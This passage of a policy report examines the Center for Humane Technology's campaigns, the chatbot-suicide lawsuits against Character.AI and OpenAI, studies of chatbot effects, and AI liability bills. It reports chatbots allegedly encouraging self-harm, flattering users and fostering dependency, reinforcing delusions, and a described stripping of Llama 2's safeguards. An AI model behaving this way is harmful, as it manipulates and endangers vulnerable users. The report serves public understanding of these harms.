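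| The founders | They stayed in the case for the time being | Whether the court had power over them; they could raise this again after 90 days |
| Intentional infliction of emotional distress | Dismissed | – |

Google told reporters that it "did not create, design, or manage" the app, according to Claims Journal (2025).

Garcia's allies have overstated what the order decided. Tech Justice Law says the judge concluded that chatbot output lacks the human intent needed for speech, but she only declined to decide the question. The Center for Humane Technology credits her with having "pierced the corporate veil" to reach the founders, but she only gave Garcia time to gather evidence on that point.

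Free-speech advocates thought the judge was wrong even to leave the question undecided. FIRE, a civil-liberties group, urged her in its *Proposed Amicus Brief in Support of Appeal* (2025) to let a higher court take it up at once, arguing that putting words together to convey a message is speech. The law professor Eric Goldman went further in *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, calling the line between an app's design and its content illusory.

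Goldman's objection is weak when the alleged defect is a missing age check or report button, which is easy to separate from anything a character writes. The features CHT objects to most are a character's "Uhm", its declarations of love and its claim to be human. The objection is strong for these because they consist of words, so a court that treats them as design defects is also ruling on what a chatbot may say.

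No higher court ruled on this question in Garcia's case. In January 2026 Character.AI and Google agreed in principle to settle five cases, including hers, brought by families in Florida, Texas, Colorado and New York. They did not disclose the terms, and the filings contain no admission of liability (Nolan, 2026, *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuits over teen suicides*). A settlement does not prove that the app caused a death or that the companies were legally responsible, because companies also settle weak claims to avoid the cost and publicity of a trial.

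### The Texas case and Raine v. OpenAI

Two Texas families filed one of the settled suits in December 2024. One family alleged that a chatbot had encouraged their 17-year-old son to harm himself and suggested that killing his parents was a reasonable response to limits on screen time. CHT says the case resulted from Garcia's and prompted an investigation by the state's attorney general. Character.AI tried to move the dispute into private arbitration. The boy's mother told the Senate that the company relied on terms he had supposedly accepted at 15, which capped its liability at $100.

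The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian, sued OpenAI in August 2025, and CHT again gave technical advice. The case extended the campaign from apps that sell companionship to a general-purpose assistant. Adam first used ChatGPT for schoolwork and later confided suicidal thoughts to it. His parents allege that it encouraged him and drew him away from people who could have helped.

OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused Adam's death. In its reply to the court that November, the company argued that he had been suicidal long before he used ChatGPT, that he had broken its terms of use, and that ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times. The first point is important because a jury would have to separate the chatbot's influence from an existing illness. The last helps OpenAI less than it seems to, because it suggests that the system detected the danger more than 100 times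 and continued the conversation. On the day the family sued, OpenAI had acknowledged that its safeguards can become less reliable in long conversations.

Nolan listed Raine among the cases ongoing in January 2026. More have followed, and California has coordinated many of the private suits against OpenAI in one proceeding. KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight* (2026) reported that on 1 December families were still finding out whether OpenAI can be held legally responsible.

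Eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI on 14 October 2026, four months after Florida did. They chiefly accuse the company of making false promises about safety, but Bernard and Hendrix (2026), in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, note that they also accuse it of using flattery and imitation emotion to manipulate users and make them dependent. That second accusation more or less describes the race to intimacy.

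### What chatbots do to most people

A 2025 Common Sense Media survey found that 72% of American teenagers had tried a companion chatbot and that over half used them regularly. With this many users, severe harm ought to be easy to find if it were typical.

The best-known experiment is a trial by OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab, which Cathy Mengying Fang and colleagues reported in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (2025). They randomly assigned 981 adults to use ChatGPT for four weeks through text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice, and to talk about personal matters, impersonal matters or whatever they liked. By the end, participants were slightly less lonely on average but socialised slightly less. The differences between the groups were small.

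Participants who chose to use ChatGPT most were lonelier and more dependent on it, the result campaigners like to quote. But the researchers assigned only the type of chatbot and let participants decide how much to use it, so lonely people may just talk to it more. Use averaged only about five minutes a day. The trial also had no group without a chatbot, so it can't show whether ChatGPT caused the average changes.

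Other studies found a benefit, at least in the short term. In *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2025), De Freitas and colleagues found that a session with a companion chatbot relieved loneliness about as much as talking to another person, and more than watching videos. For *Loneliness and suicide mitigation for students using GPT3-enabled chatbots* (2024), Bethanie Maples and colleagues surveyed 1,006 students who used the companion app Replika. Thirty of them, or 3%, said it had stopped them from thinking about suicide. These were self-reports with no comparison group, but the lawsuits' accounts of harm have the same limits, so it would be odd to believe only one set.

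The relief doesn't seem to improve people's wellbeing much over weeks. Hannah Rose Kirk and colleagues ran randomised trials with 3,532 people, published in December 2025 as *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*. They adjusted how strongly a model sought a relationship with the user. Moderately relationship-seeking models produced the most attachment, yet a month of regular conversation brought no detectable gain in psychological or social health. This is close to what CHT would predict, in that people wanted more of something that wasn't helping them, though it wasn't measurably harming them either.

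In *Is a random human peer better than a highly supportive chatbot in reducing loneliness over time?* (2026), Ruo-Ning Li and colleagues had about 300 first-year students each spend two weeks texting a randomly chosen fellow student, texting a supportive chatbot or writing a short journal. Only texting a fellow student clearly reduced loneliness. Texting the chatbot did about as well as writing the journal.

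### Rare and severe cases

None of these trials could have detected the harm alleged in the lawsuits, and a small average effect doesn't rule out a large number of terrible outcomes. If a study of 981 people found no case of serious harm, the true rate could still be as high as about 0.3% (roughly three divided by the number of participants). That would be 2.4 million of the 800 million people who used ChatGPT each week in late 2025.

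In October 2025, OpenAI published estimates that in a given week 0.15% of ChatGPT users, about 1.2 million people, had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, and 0.07%, about 560,000, showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. These estimates count users in danger, whether or not ChatGPT contributed to it. About 5% of American adults seriously consider suicide in any year, and many of them will mention it to whoever or whatever is available.

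Clinical records come closer to measuring harm. In *Potentially Harmful Consequences of Artificial Intelligence (AI) Chatbot Use Among Patients With Mental Illness* (2026), Søren Dinesen Østergaard and colleagues searched the notes of about 54,000 Danish psychiatric patients and found 38 whose chatbot use appeared to have harmed them, most often by reinforcing delusions. Doctors rarely ask about chatbots, so the real number is probably higher. All of these patients were already ill, which supports the companies' point about prior illness but also means the companies can predict who is most at risk.

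In *Who's in Charge?* (2026), Mrinank Sharma and colleagues used an automated system to examine 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude for signs that the chatbot was distorting users' beliefs, values or actions. Fewer than one in 1,000 conversations were severe cases. But users rated the riskier conversations more highly than others, so a company that trains its chatbot on user approval could make the problem worse without noticing.

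CHT has started to gather its own evidence. It supports a research coalition on AI's psychological harms, which Fairplay, a children's advocacy group, has also joined. It also runs "AI psychosocial evaluations". CHT's *Humane Product Design* says only that these measure the real-world impact of AI products and gives no methods or results, so they can't yet count as evidence for or against CHT's case.

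### New limits, and what they cost

Character.AI announced in October 2025 that it would bar users under 18 from open-ended chats with its characters, and it introduced age checks. This was the clearest product change to follow the lawsuits. Even the families' lawyers had reservations, because suddenly losing a chatbot could hurt young people who depended on it.

That same month California adopted SB 243, which took effect on 1 January 2026. Companies that run companion chatbots must tell users they are talking to a machine whenever a reasonable person might think otherwise, and must have a procedure for responding to users' suicidal thoughts. If they know a user is a minor, they must also remind the user at least every three hours that the chatbot isn't human, and take steps to prevent sexually explicit images. People injured by a violation can sue for at least $1,000 per violation.

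The law barely restricts human-like design. A chatbot may still tell a child that it loves her, as long as it reminds her every three hours that it is not human. People can also become attached to something they know is a machine. Linnea Laestadius and Celeste Campos-Castillo argue in *Reminders that chatbots are not human are risky* (2026) that the reminders could deepen an isolated user's distress.

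Stricter protection for children requires companies to identify which users are children, and that reduces everyone's privacy. In October 2025 the chat service Discord disclosed that a breach at a contractor might have exposed about 70,000 users' identity documents, collected largely to check ages. Age checks are therefore a difficult issue for CHT, which objects to companies holding intimate data and would not want them to link it to identity documents. SB 243 largely avoids the problem by applying its rules for minors only when the company knows a user's age, but that gives companies a reason not to find out how old their users are.

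Goldman argued that the First Amendment forbids all compulsory age checks online. That is no longer true as a general rule, because the Supreme Court upheld Texas's age checks for pornography sites in June 2025. It is harder to say whether a state could require them for ordinary conversation with a chatbot.

### From companion chatbots to "AI Drift"

In 2026 CHT widened its argument to cover almost every use of AI. It convened twelve experts, mostly in law and philosophy, to consider relationships, thinking, inner life, identity and work. The resulting paper, *Preserving What Makes Us Human*, calls for a ban on dangerous and deceptive human-like design. It also calls for products that prompt people to think, and for companies not to monitor or steer users' emotions, copy their identities without consent or build systems to replace human work. These demands are based on the idea that effort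 and discomfort, which the experts call "friction", are part of what gives relationships and achievements their value.

CHT calls the gradual loss of these things "AI Drift". Its examples include asking AI for help before trying something alone, and discovering that a machine wrote a colleague's warm message. CHT's *Stop the AI Drift* announced a public campaign for mid-September 2026, with subway billboards, influencer content and creator collaborations.

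The evidence is strongest on how chatbots affect thinking. In *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning* (2025), Hamsa Bastani and colleagues gave nearly 1,000 Turkish secondary-school students different kinds of help with mathematics. Students with an ordinary chatbot did 48% better on practice problems than those without one, but 17% worse on a later exam taken without it. A version that gave hints instead of answers largely eliminated the gap in exam scores. This supports CHT's demand for products that prompt thinking, and it counts against the word "drift", because the harm depended on how the researchers set up the tool.

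The month-long trials offer much less support for the claims about relationships. They found attachment and a little less socialising, which falls far short of an erosion of humanity, though a month is too short to rule one out. The demands about identity and work rest mostly on values. Someone can object to an AI copying their voice without proof that it harms them. But "AI Drift" is also a factual claim that people are changing, and CHT hasn't said what measurement would disprove it.

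## What they ask governments to do, and the case against it

Tristan Harris testified at three congressional hearings between 2019 and 2021, all of them about social media. In June 2019 he appeared before a Senate subcommittee alongside a Google director, according to the witness list in the Senate Commerce Committee's *Optimizing for Engagement* (2019). He argued that platforms should owe their users a duty of care, as doctors and lawyers do, because they have so much power over them. In his written statement, *Persuasive Technology & Optimizing for Engagement*, he also recalled that Fred Rogers, the children's television presenter, had appealed to the same committee 50 years earlier, and he hoped for a decision that would do as much for children online.

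At the House Energy and Commerce Committee's January 2020 hearing, *Americans at Risk* (2020), Harris said he wanted existing agencies to extend their work to the online world. Nextgov's *Experts Recommend Expanding Agencies' Authorities to Combat Online Deception* (2020) quotes him as saying that Congress couldn't just "bring some new agency around and regulate all of the virtual world". In April 2021 he told a Senate Judiciary subcommittee that content moderation couldn't repair a business that depends on capturing attention, and urged senators to address the business model.

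Neither founder nor anyone on CHT's staff appears to have testified about AI at a public hearing of Congress since then. CHT's *Policy in Action* quotes two outsiders from a 2024 hearing, Helen Toner and David Evan Harris, when it describes CHT's influence on the Senate's debate about AI liability.

Harris spoke to senators about AI in private in September 2023, when he joined Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg, Sam Altman and others at a closed forum that Chuck Schumer, then majority leader, held at the Capitol. People in the room told reporters that Harris described stripping the safeguards from Meta's Llama 2 model for $800 and getting instructions for a biological weapon. Zuckerberg replied that anyone could find the same information online. There is no public transcript, so outsiders can't judge who made the stronger argument.

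The forums led to the U.S. Senate's *Roadmap for AI policy in the United States Senate* (2024). Alondra Nelson, who had led work on an AI Bill of Rights in the Biden White House, complained in Tech Policy Press' *US Senate AI report meets mostly disappointment, condemnation* that a year behind closed doors had produced a plan without corporate accountability, which CHT wanted most.

### From leaked models to *The AI Roadmap*

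In 2023 the founders made a few narrow proposals. They wanted AI companies to check who their customers are, as banks do, and to pay for the damage others do with a model that leaks. Meta's first Llama model had leaked online that March.

CHT turned these ideas into a general scheme a year later in *A Framework for Incentivizing Responsible Artificial Intelligence Development and Use*. The scheme covers "inherently dangerous" AI, meaning the most capable models and any system used for high-risk purposes such as hiring, medical devices or influencing elections. Developers would have to test these systems and publish an "AI Data Sheet" on their training data, risks and test results, modelled on the safety sheets for hazardous chemicals. In return, courts would presume that a company that followed the rules had taken reasonable care, and the injured person would have to prove otherwise. The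 Commerce Department would keep the data sheets for the most capable models, which fits Harris's earlier preference for existing agencies.

CHT released *The AI Roadmap*, the Center for Humane Technology's broadest set of proposals, in April 2026. It has seven principles:

1. Companies should build AI safely and transparently.
2. AI companies owe the public a duty of care.
3. AI design should put human well-being at its centre.
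4. AI should not automate away meaningful work and human dignity.
5. AI innovation should not come at the expense of rights and freedom.
6. AI should have internationally agreed limits.
7. Society should balance the power that AI brings.

Some of these proposals are much closer to law than others. In CHT's *Here's Our Roadmap to a Better AI Future*, senior policy analyst Pete Furlong admits that there is "no silver bullet policy" for jobs. He suggests apprenticeships, taxes that favour employing people, and contributions from AI companies to help displaced workers.

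### Testing, whistleblowers and personhood

CHT wants AI models to be independently tested before release, and to require audits and certificates like those already required for banks and consumer products. Its policy director, Camille Carlton, says AI companies "can't grade their own homework". CHT also endorsed the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, which would bar companies from punishing employees who report AI dangers or legal violations. This protection would extend to models that are never released, where employees may be the only people who know about a danger.

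A duty of care is broader than a test, since it covers any harm a company could foresee. Senate negotiators took up the idea in September 2026, discussing a legal responsibility to design safe products, with a role for federal courts, according to Rozen's *US Senate negotiators consider requiring AI firms to mitigate known major risks* (2026). The commerce secretary could ask developers for proof of reasonable precautions, according to Ya Libnan's *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026).

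CHT also wants laws that deny AI systems legal personhood, the status that lets a corporation own property, make contracts and defend itself in court. Carlton fears that companies would use it to avoid liability, leaving a grieving family to sue the chatbot, which has no money and no reason to change. She traces the danger to Character.AI's free-speech defence in the Garcia case. This is a stretch, because that defence rested on users' rights, and readers have a right to receive books without books being persons. Personhood wouldn't automatically free the maker from liability either, since employers answer for the acts of their employees, who are legal persons.

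A ban on AI personhood would still have few downsides, and it would settle the question before anyone has a financial stake in it. Harris said in April 2026 that legislators in nine states had introduced bills to restrict AI personhood.

CHT argues for international limits on the grounds that no country benefits from AI that escapes human control or escalates a conflict faster than people can respond. Its summary of this principle calls for cooperation but doesn't specify a threshold or who would inspect for compliance. Those are the hard parts of any such agreement, as the companies' own argument about perplexity showed.

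### How product liability would work

Product liability is the proposal that has gone furthest in Congress. Catherine Sharkey argues in *Products Liability for Artificial Intelligence* (2024) that product liability is one of the most promising approaches to AI harm because it focuses on defects in the product itself. Senators Dick Durbin, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, introduced the *AI LEAD Act* (2025) to apply such liability to AI nationwide.

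Under the bill, an injured person can win against a developer by proving that it designed the system carelessly, failed to give adequate warnings, or broke an express promise about the system. The person can also win by proving that the system was defective and unreasonably dangerous. This last ground is strict liability, so the developer has to pay even if it took every possible care.

Someone who alleges careless design must usually also show that the developer could have reduced the risk by choosing a reasonable alternative. Companies could no longer use their terms and conditions to waive users' rights or unreasonably limit what they owe. That would probably rule out the $100 cap that Character.AI relied on against a Texas family.

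The bill is tougher on companies than CHT's own framework.

| | CHT's 2024 framework | AI LEAD Act |
|---|---|---|
| Systems covered | The most capable models and high-risk uses | Almost any software that makes or helps make decisions |
| Small firms | Exempts those that only use AI, not those that develop it | No exemption |
| Liability without carelessness | No | Yes, for defective and unreasonably dangerous systems |
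| If the company followed safety rules | The court presumes it took reasonable care | The court may consider this, but can still find a defect |

The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Durbin, Hawley Introduce Bill Allowing Victims To Sue AI Companies* lists twelve organisations that endorsed the bill at its launch. They include Tech Justice Law, which represents Megan Garcia, and the American Association for Justice, whose members are trial lawyers and would gain work from the bill. CHT is not on the list, though Furlong has since cited the bill with approval. Two more senators, Peter Welch and Angus King, cosponsored the bill in March 2026, but PRIA's *AI LEAD Act*, a bill-tracking page, showed no roll-call vote by that August.

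### An invented example

In its framework, CHT weighs the likelihood and seriousness of a harm against the burden of preventing it, including any loss of usefulness. Lawyers often write this test as a formula from a 1947 opinion by Judge Learned Hand. Under the formula, a company is careless if it skips a precaution whose burden (B) is less than the probability of harm (P) times the size of the loss (L).

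Suppose, for illustration, that a homework chatbot has a million teenage users, and five of them a year come to serious harm after confiding in it. A safeguard that passes such conversations to a trained person would prevent 40% of these cases, or two a year. If each case counts as a $10 million loss, the safeguard saves $20 million. It costs $3 million to run, and its false alarms make the product less useful, which costs another $5 million. The total cost of $8 million is much less than the savings, so the company is careless to leave the safeguard out. If it prevented only 10% of cases, it would save $5 million, which is less than it costs, and the company could reasonably do without it.

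The five families could still lose. Each has to prove that the lack of the safeguard more likely than not caused the harm, and the safeguard would have helped only 40% of them. If statistics are the only evidence, the company pays nothing for a plainly careless decision. If the safeguard worked in 60% of cases, all five families could win $10 million each, and the company would pay $50 million for three preventable injuries.

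Real cases have better evidence than this, because chat logs record exactly what the system wrote and when. But the logs can't show what the user would have done if the system had written something else. The AI LEAD Act lets a court infer a defect from the kind of accident that defects ordinarily cause. This would help someone whose self-driving car swerved into a wall, but it would help much less after a suicide, because suicides usually have several causes.

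A court would also have to decide what a careful developer would have done. Hyperdimensional's *How Should AI Liability Work?* points out that lawyers have struggled for decades to define a standard of care for software. Data sheets and agreed tests would help by giving the court something to compare the developer's conduct with.

Even with perfect proof, the threat of a lawsuit would do little extra to deter a disaster that would bankrupt a company many times over, because the company can't pay out more than it owns. Governments need the other tools on CHT's list to deter disasters that large.

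### Small developers and open models

Opponents of liability argue that it would crush small developers and people who publish models for anyone to download. The text of the AI LEAD Act lends support to this argument, because its definition of a developer includes someone who writes software for personal use and sets no threshold for size or revenue. A large company can afford to defend itself against a weak claim, but a volunteer who gives a model away has no income from it to pay for a defense.

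Open models raise a further difficulty because nobody can recall a model that thousands of people have already downloaded, whereas a company that runs its own chatbot can fix it overnight. The bill protects developers from strict liability for harm caused solely by someone else's substantial modification, provided they hadn't authorised or reasonably anticipated that modification. People routinely remove the safeguards from open models, so a developer would find it hard to argue that it hadn't anticipated this, and Harris's story about Llama 2 would be useful evidence against the developer.

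The Future of Life Institute (2026), which has drafted a model liability bill for states, replies that the present system already hurts small firms, because large developers use contracts to push responsibility onto businesses that build on their models but can do little to test or repair them. This is a good answer for a start-up that rents a model from OpenAI, but not for one that trains its own. CHT's framework handles the problem better than the bill because it covers only the riskiest systems, although it too has no exemption for small developers.

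The bill would also apply to harm from before it became law, which the National Law Review says could raise concerns about due process and fairness. Families already in court might benefit, but the usual argument for liability, that it makes companies more careful, doesn't support this part because a new law can't change how companies acted before it passed.

### The patchwork and preemption

Legislators in all 50 states introduced AI bills in 2025, and 38 states enacted about 100 measures, according to Leake & Andersson's *Product Liability Claims Against AI Developers*. The Congressional Research Service's *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* reports a common complaint that this patchwork of state laws creates difficulties for companies. Many companies want preemption, in which federal law overrides state laws.

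Carlton says companies have "weaponized" the idea of a patchwork to stop regulation altogether. Furlong is more conciliatory, saying the country needs both state laws, because states respond faster, and federal law, because it protects everyone. The companies' complaint does have some merit. CHT itself objected in its framework that liability standards differ from state to state, and Brookings' *Products liability law as a way to address AI harms* argues for more consistency. The AI LEAD Act would set a national minimum and let states go further. That would help injured people in states with weak laws, but companies would still have to follow the stricter rules elsewhere.

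CHT opposed the main attempt at preemption in 2025, a ten-year moratorium on most state regulation of AI. The House of Representatives passed it in May as part of a budget bill, and the Senate removed it from the bill in July by 99 votes to 1. Carlton describes it as a rule that states "cannot regulate AI at all". The House text did exempt general laws that treat AI like other technology, but she is right that it offered no federal protection in exchange.

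Supporters tried again that December and failed to attach preemption to the annual defence bill. President Trump instead signed an executive order against state AI laws, as the *AI Governance Handbook* notes. An order can direct government lawyers to challenge state laws in court, but it can't repeal those laws.

The 2026 attempt is harder for CHT to oppose. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reported that the Senate's draft combined a duty of care and a power to block unsafe models with an override of state AI laws. The bill would give CHT something it has wanted for years, but it could remove state protections such as California's rules for companion chatbots. Whether that is a good trade depends on how strong the federal duty is and how much state law the bill displaces. The bill was still a draft in mid-September.

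Other members of Congress pursued their own bills without waiting for it. *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026) reported that Hawley and the Democrat Richard Blumenthal were pressing for a vote on their AI bill. Hawley also introduced a bill with the Democrat Chris Murphy that would make AI developers and operators criminally and civilly liable for hacking by their agents (Graham, 2026, *AI firms should be held liable for their models' actions, lawmakers say*). In October Representative Lori Trahan proposed the CLAIM Act, which would make it easier for third parties to sue developers (Wu, 2026, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*). Liability has support in both parties, but Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for 'rogue' AI agents* (2026) describes Hawley as at odds with much of his own party and the White House.

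### "What about China?"

The objection that worries politicians most is that American restraint would give China the lead. In *The AI Dilemma* in 2023, Harris and Raskin replied that the Chinese government thought language models unsafe because it couldn't control them, and was keeping them from its public. They added that Chinese companies learned by copying American releases, so slower American releases would slow both countries.

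The first half of that answer was out of date within six months, because by then China had approved several chatbots for public use. Chinese companies have since published many of the best models that anyone can download. The point about copying has held up better, since OpenAI said in January 2025 that it had evidence that the Chinese company DeepSeek had trained on the outputs of its models.

CHT now answers that most state bills concern products like consumer chatbots, and Carlton asks how those help America compete with China. This is a fair point, and it answers the objection to rules on companion chatbots, but not the objection to tests or limits for the most powerful models, which matter to armies and intelligence agencies as well as consumers.

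The size of the American lead over China matters for proposals that would slow AI companies down. The research group Epoch AI estimated in early 2026 that Chinese models had trailed the best American ones by about seven months on average since 2023. A four-week safety test would use up about an eighth of that lead if the company stopped all other work, and much less if it kept training its next model. The six-month pause that both founders endorsed in 2023 would have used up nearly all of it, unless China had paused too. This supports Senator Mark Warner's argument, in PBS News' *Sen. Mark Warner says U.S. can strengthen AI safety without losing race* (2026), that the country can have stronger safety rules without losing, but only if the rules are modest. A long halt would need an agreement with Beijing.

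CHT makes two different arguments about China. In its 2024 framework, it promised that guardrails would help the United States, and "not China", set global standards, while in its 2026 principles it calls for easing tension over the race. Countries can compete on products and cooperate on dangers, as the United States and the Soviet Union did with nuclear weapons, but a campaign that promises victory makes it harder to win support for cooperation. By September 2026 Harris was blaming the race on billionaires' egos as well as on companies and countries, according to TMZ's *A.I. Ethicist Tristan Harris Says Tech Race Is Battle of Companies, Countries* (2026). If he is right, a treaty between governments would remove only part of the pressure to race.

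### The campaign for voters

Harris and Raskin say that only a "human movement" can outweigh the trillions of dollars behind AI. CHT's page for viewers of *The AI Doc* invites them to join an organised version, the Human Movement, and lists allies as different as Fairplay, the Center for AI Safety and a group of engaged Buddhists. The founders use the term so loosely that the movement is easy to join and almost impossible to measure. In their April 2026 podcast, it includes employees who threaten to resign over mass surveillance, countries that ban social media for children, and a passenger who puts down a phone to smile at a baby.

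CHT had already signed *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* that March. Its 34 principles include a ban on AI personhood and criminal liability for executives whose products cause serious harm, according to Dawn's *Left, right and faithful unite to demand human control over AI* (2026). Supporters ranged from Steve Bannon and Glenn Beck to Ralph Nader and the American Federation of Teachers. More than 40 organisations had signed by the time of the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #70*. The alliance continued into September, when Bannon and Bernie Sanders both took part in a Washington conference on the same theme, according to CBS News' *In Washington, unlikely bedfellows like Bernie Sanders and Steve Bannon talk* (2026). The signatories would find it harder to agree on a bill, however, and many of them would disagree about how much power to give a federal regulator.

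CHT wrote a guide for candidates in the November 2026 midterm elections, *AI and the 2026 U.S. Midterms*. It covers jobs, company accountability, children, the safety of powerful systems and the public's say over AI. It cites polls in which three in four Americans worry about AI replacing jobs and seven in ten oppose a data centre in their area. CHT recommends that candidates turn down donations from AI companies. As a charity, it can't support or oppose any candidate, as it explains in a companion guide for legislators, the *AI Legislative Guide*.

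The guide's advice is not entirely consistent. It advises candidates to tell voters that Americans "don't need vast, complicated regulation", yet it recommends mandatory testing, independent audits, certification, new labour protections and changes to the tax system. It also says the industry lacks binding mechanisms such as product liability, although the judge in Garcia's case had let her product liability claims go ahead.

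Few results can be credited to the campaign. Harris points to a surge in downloads of Anthropic's app, which he put at about 250%, as proof that people can vote with their money. But those users were reacting to Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon over surveillance and autonomous weapons. Furlong cites new laws in New York, California and Colorado on testing, transparency or whistleblowers, though many other groups also worked for them. Neither of CHT's guides names a candidate who adopted its proposals or refused the industry's money.
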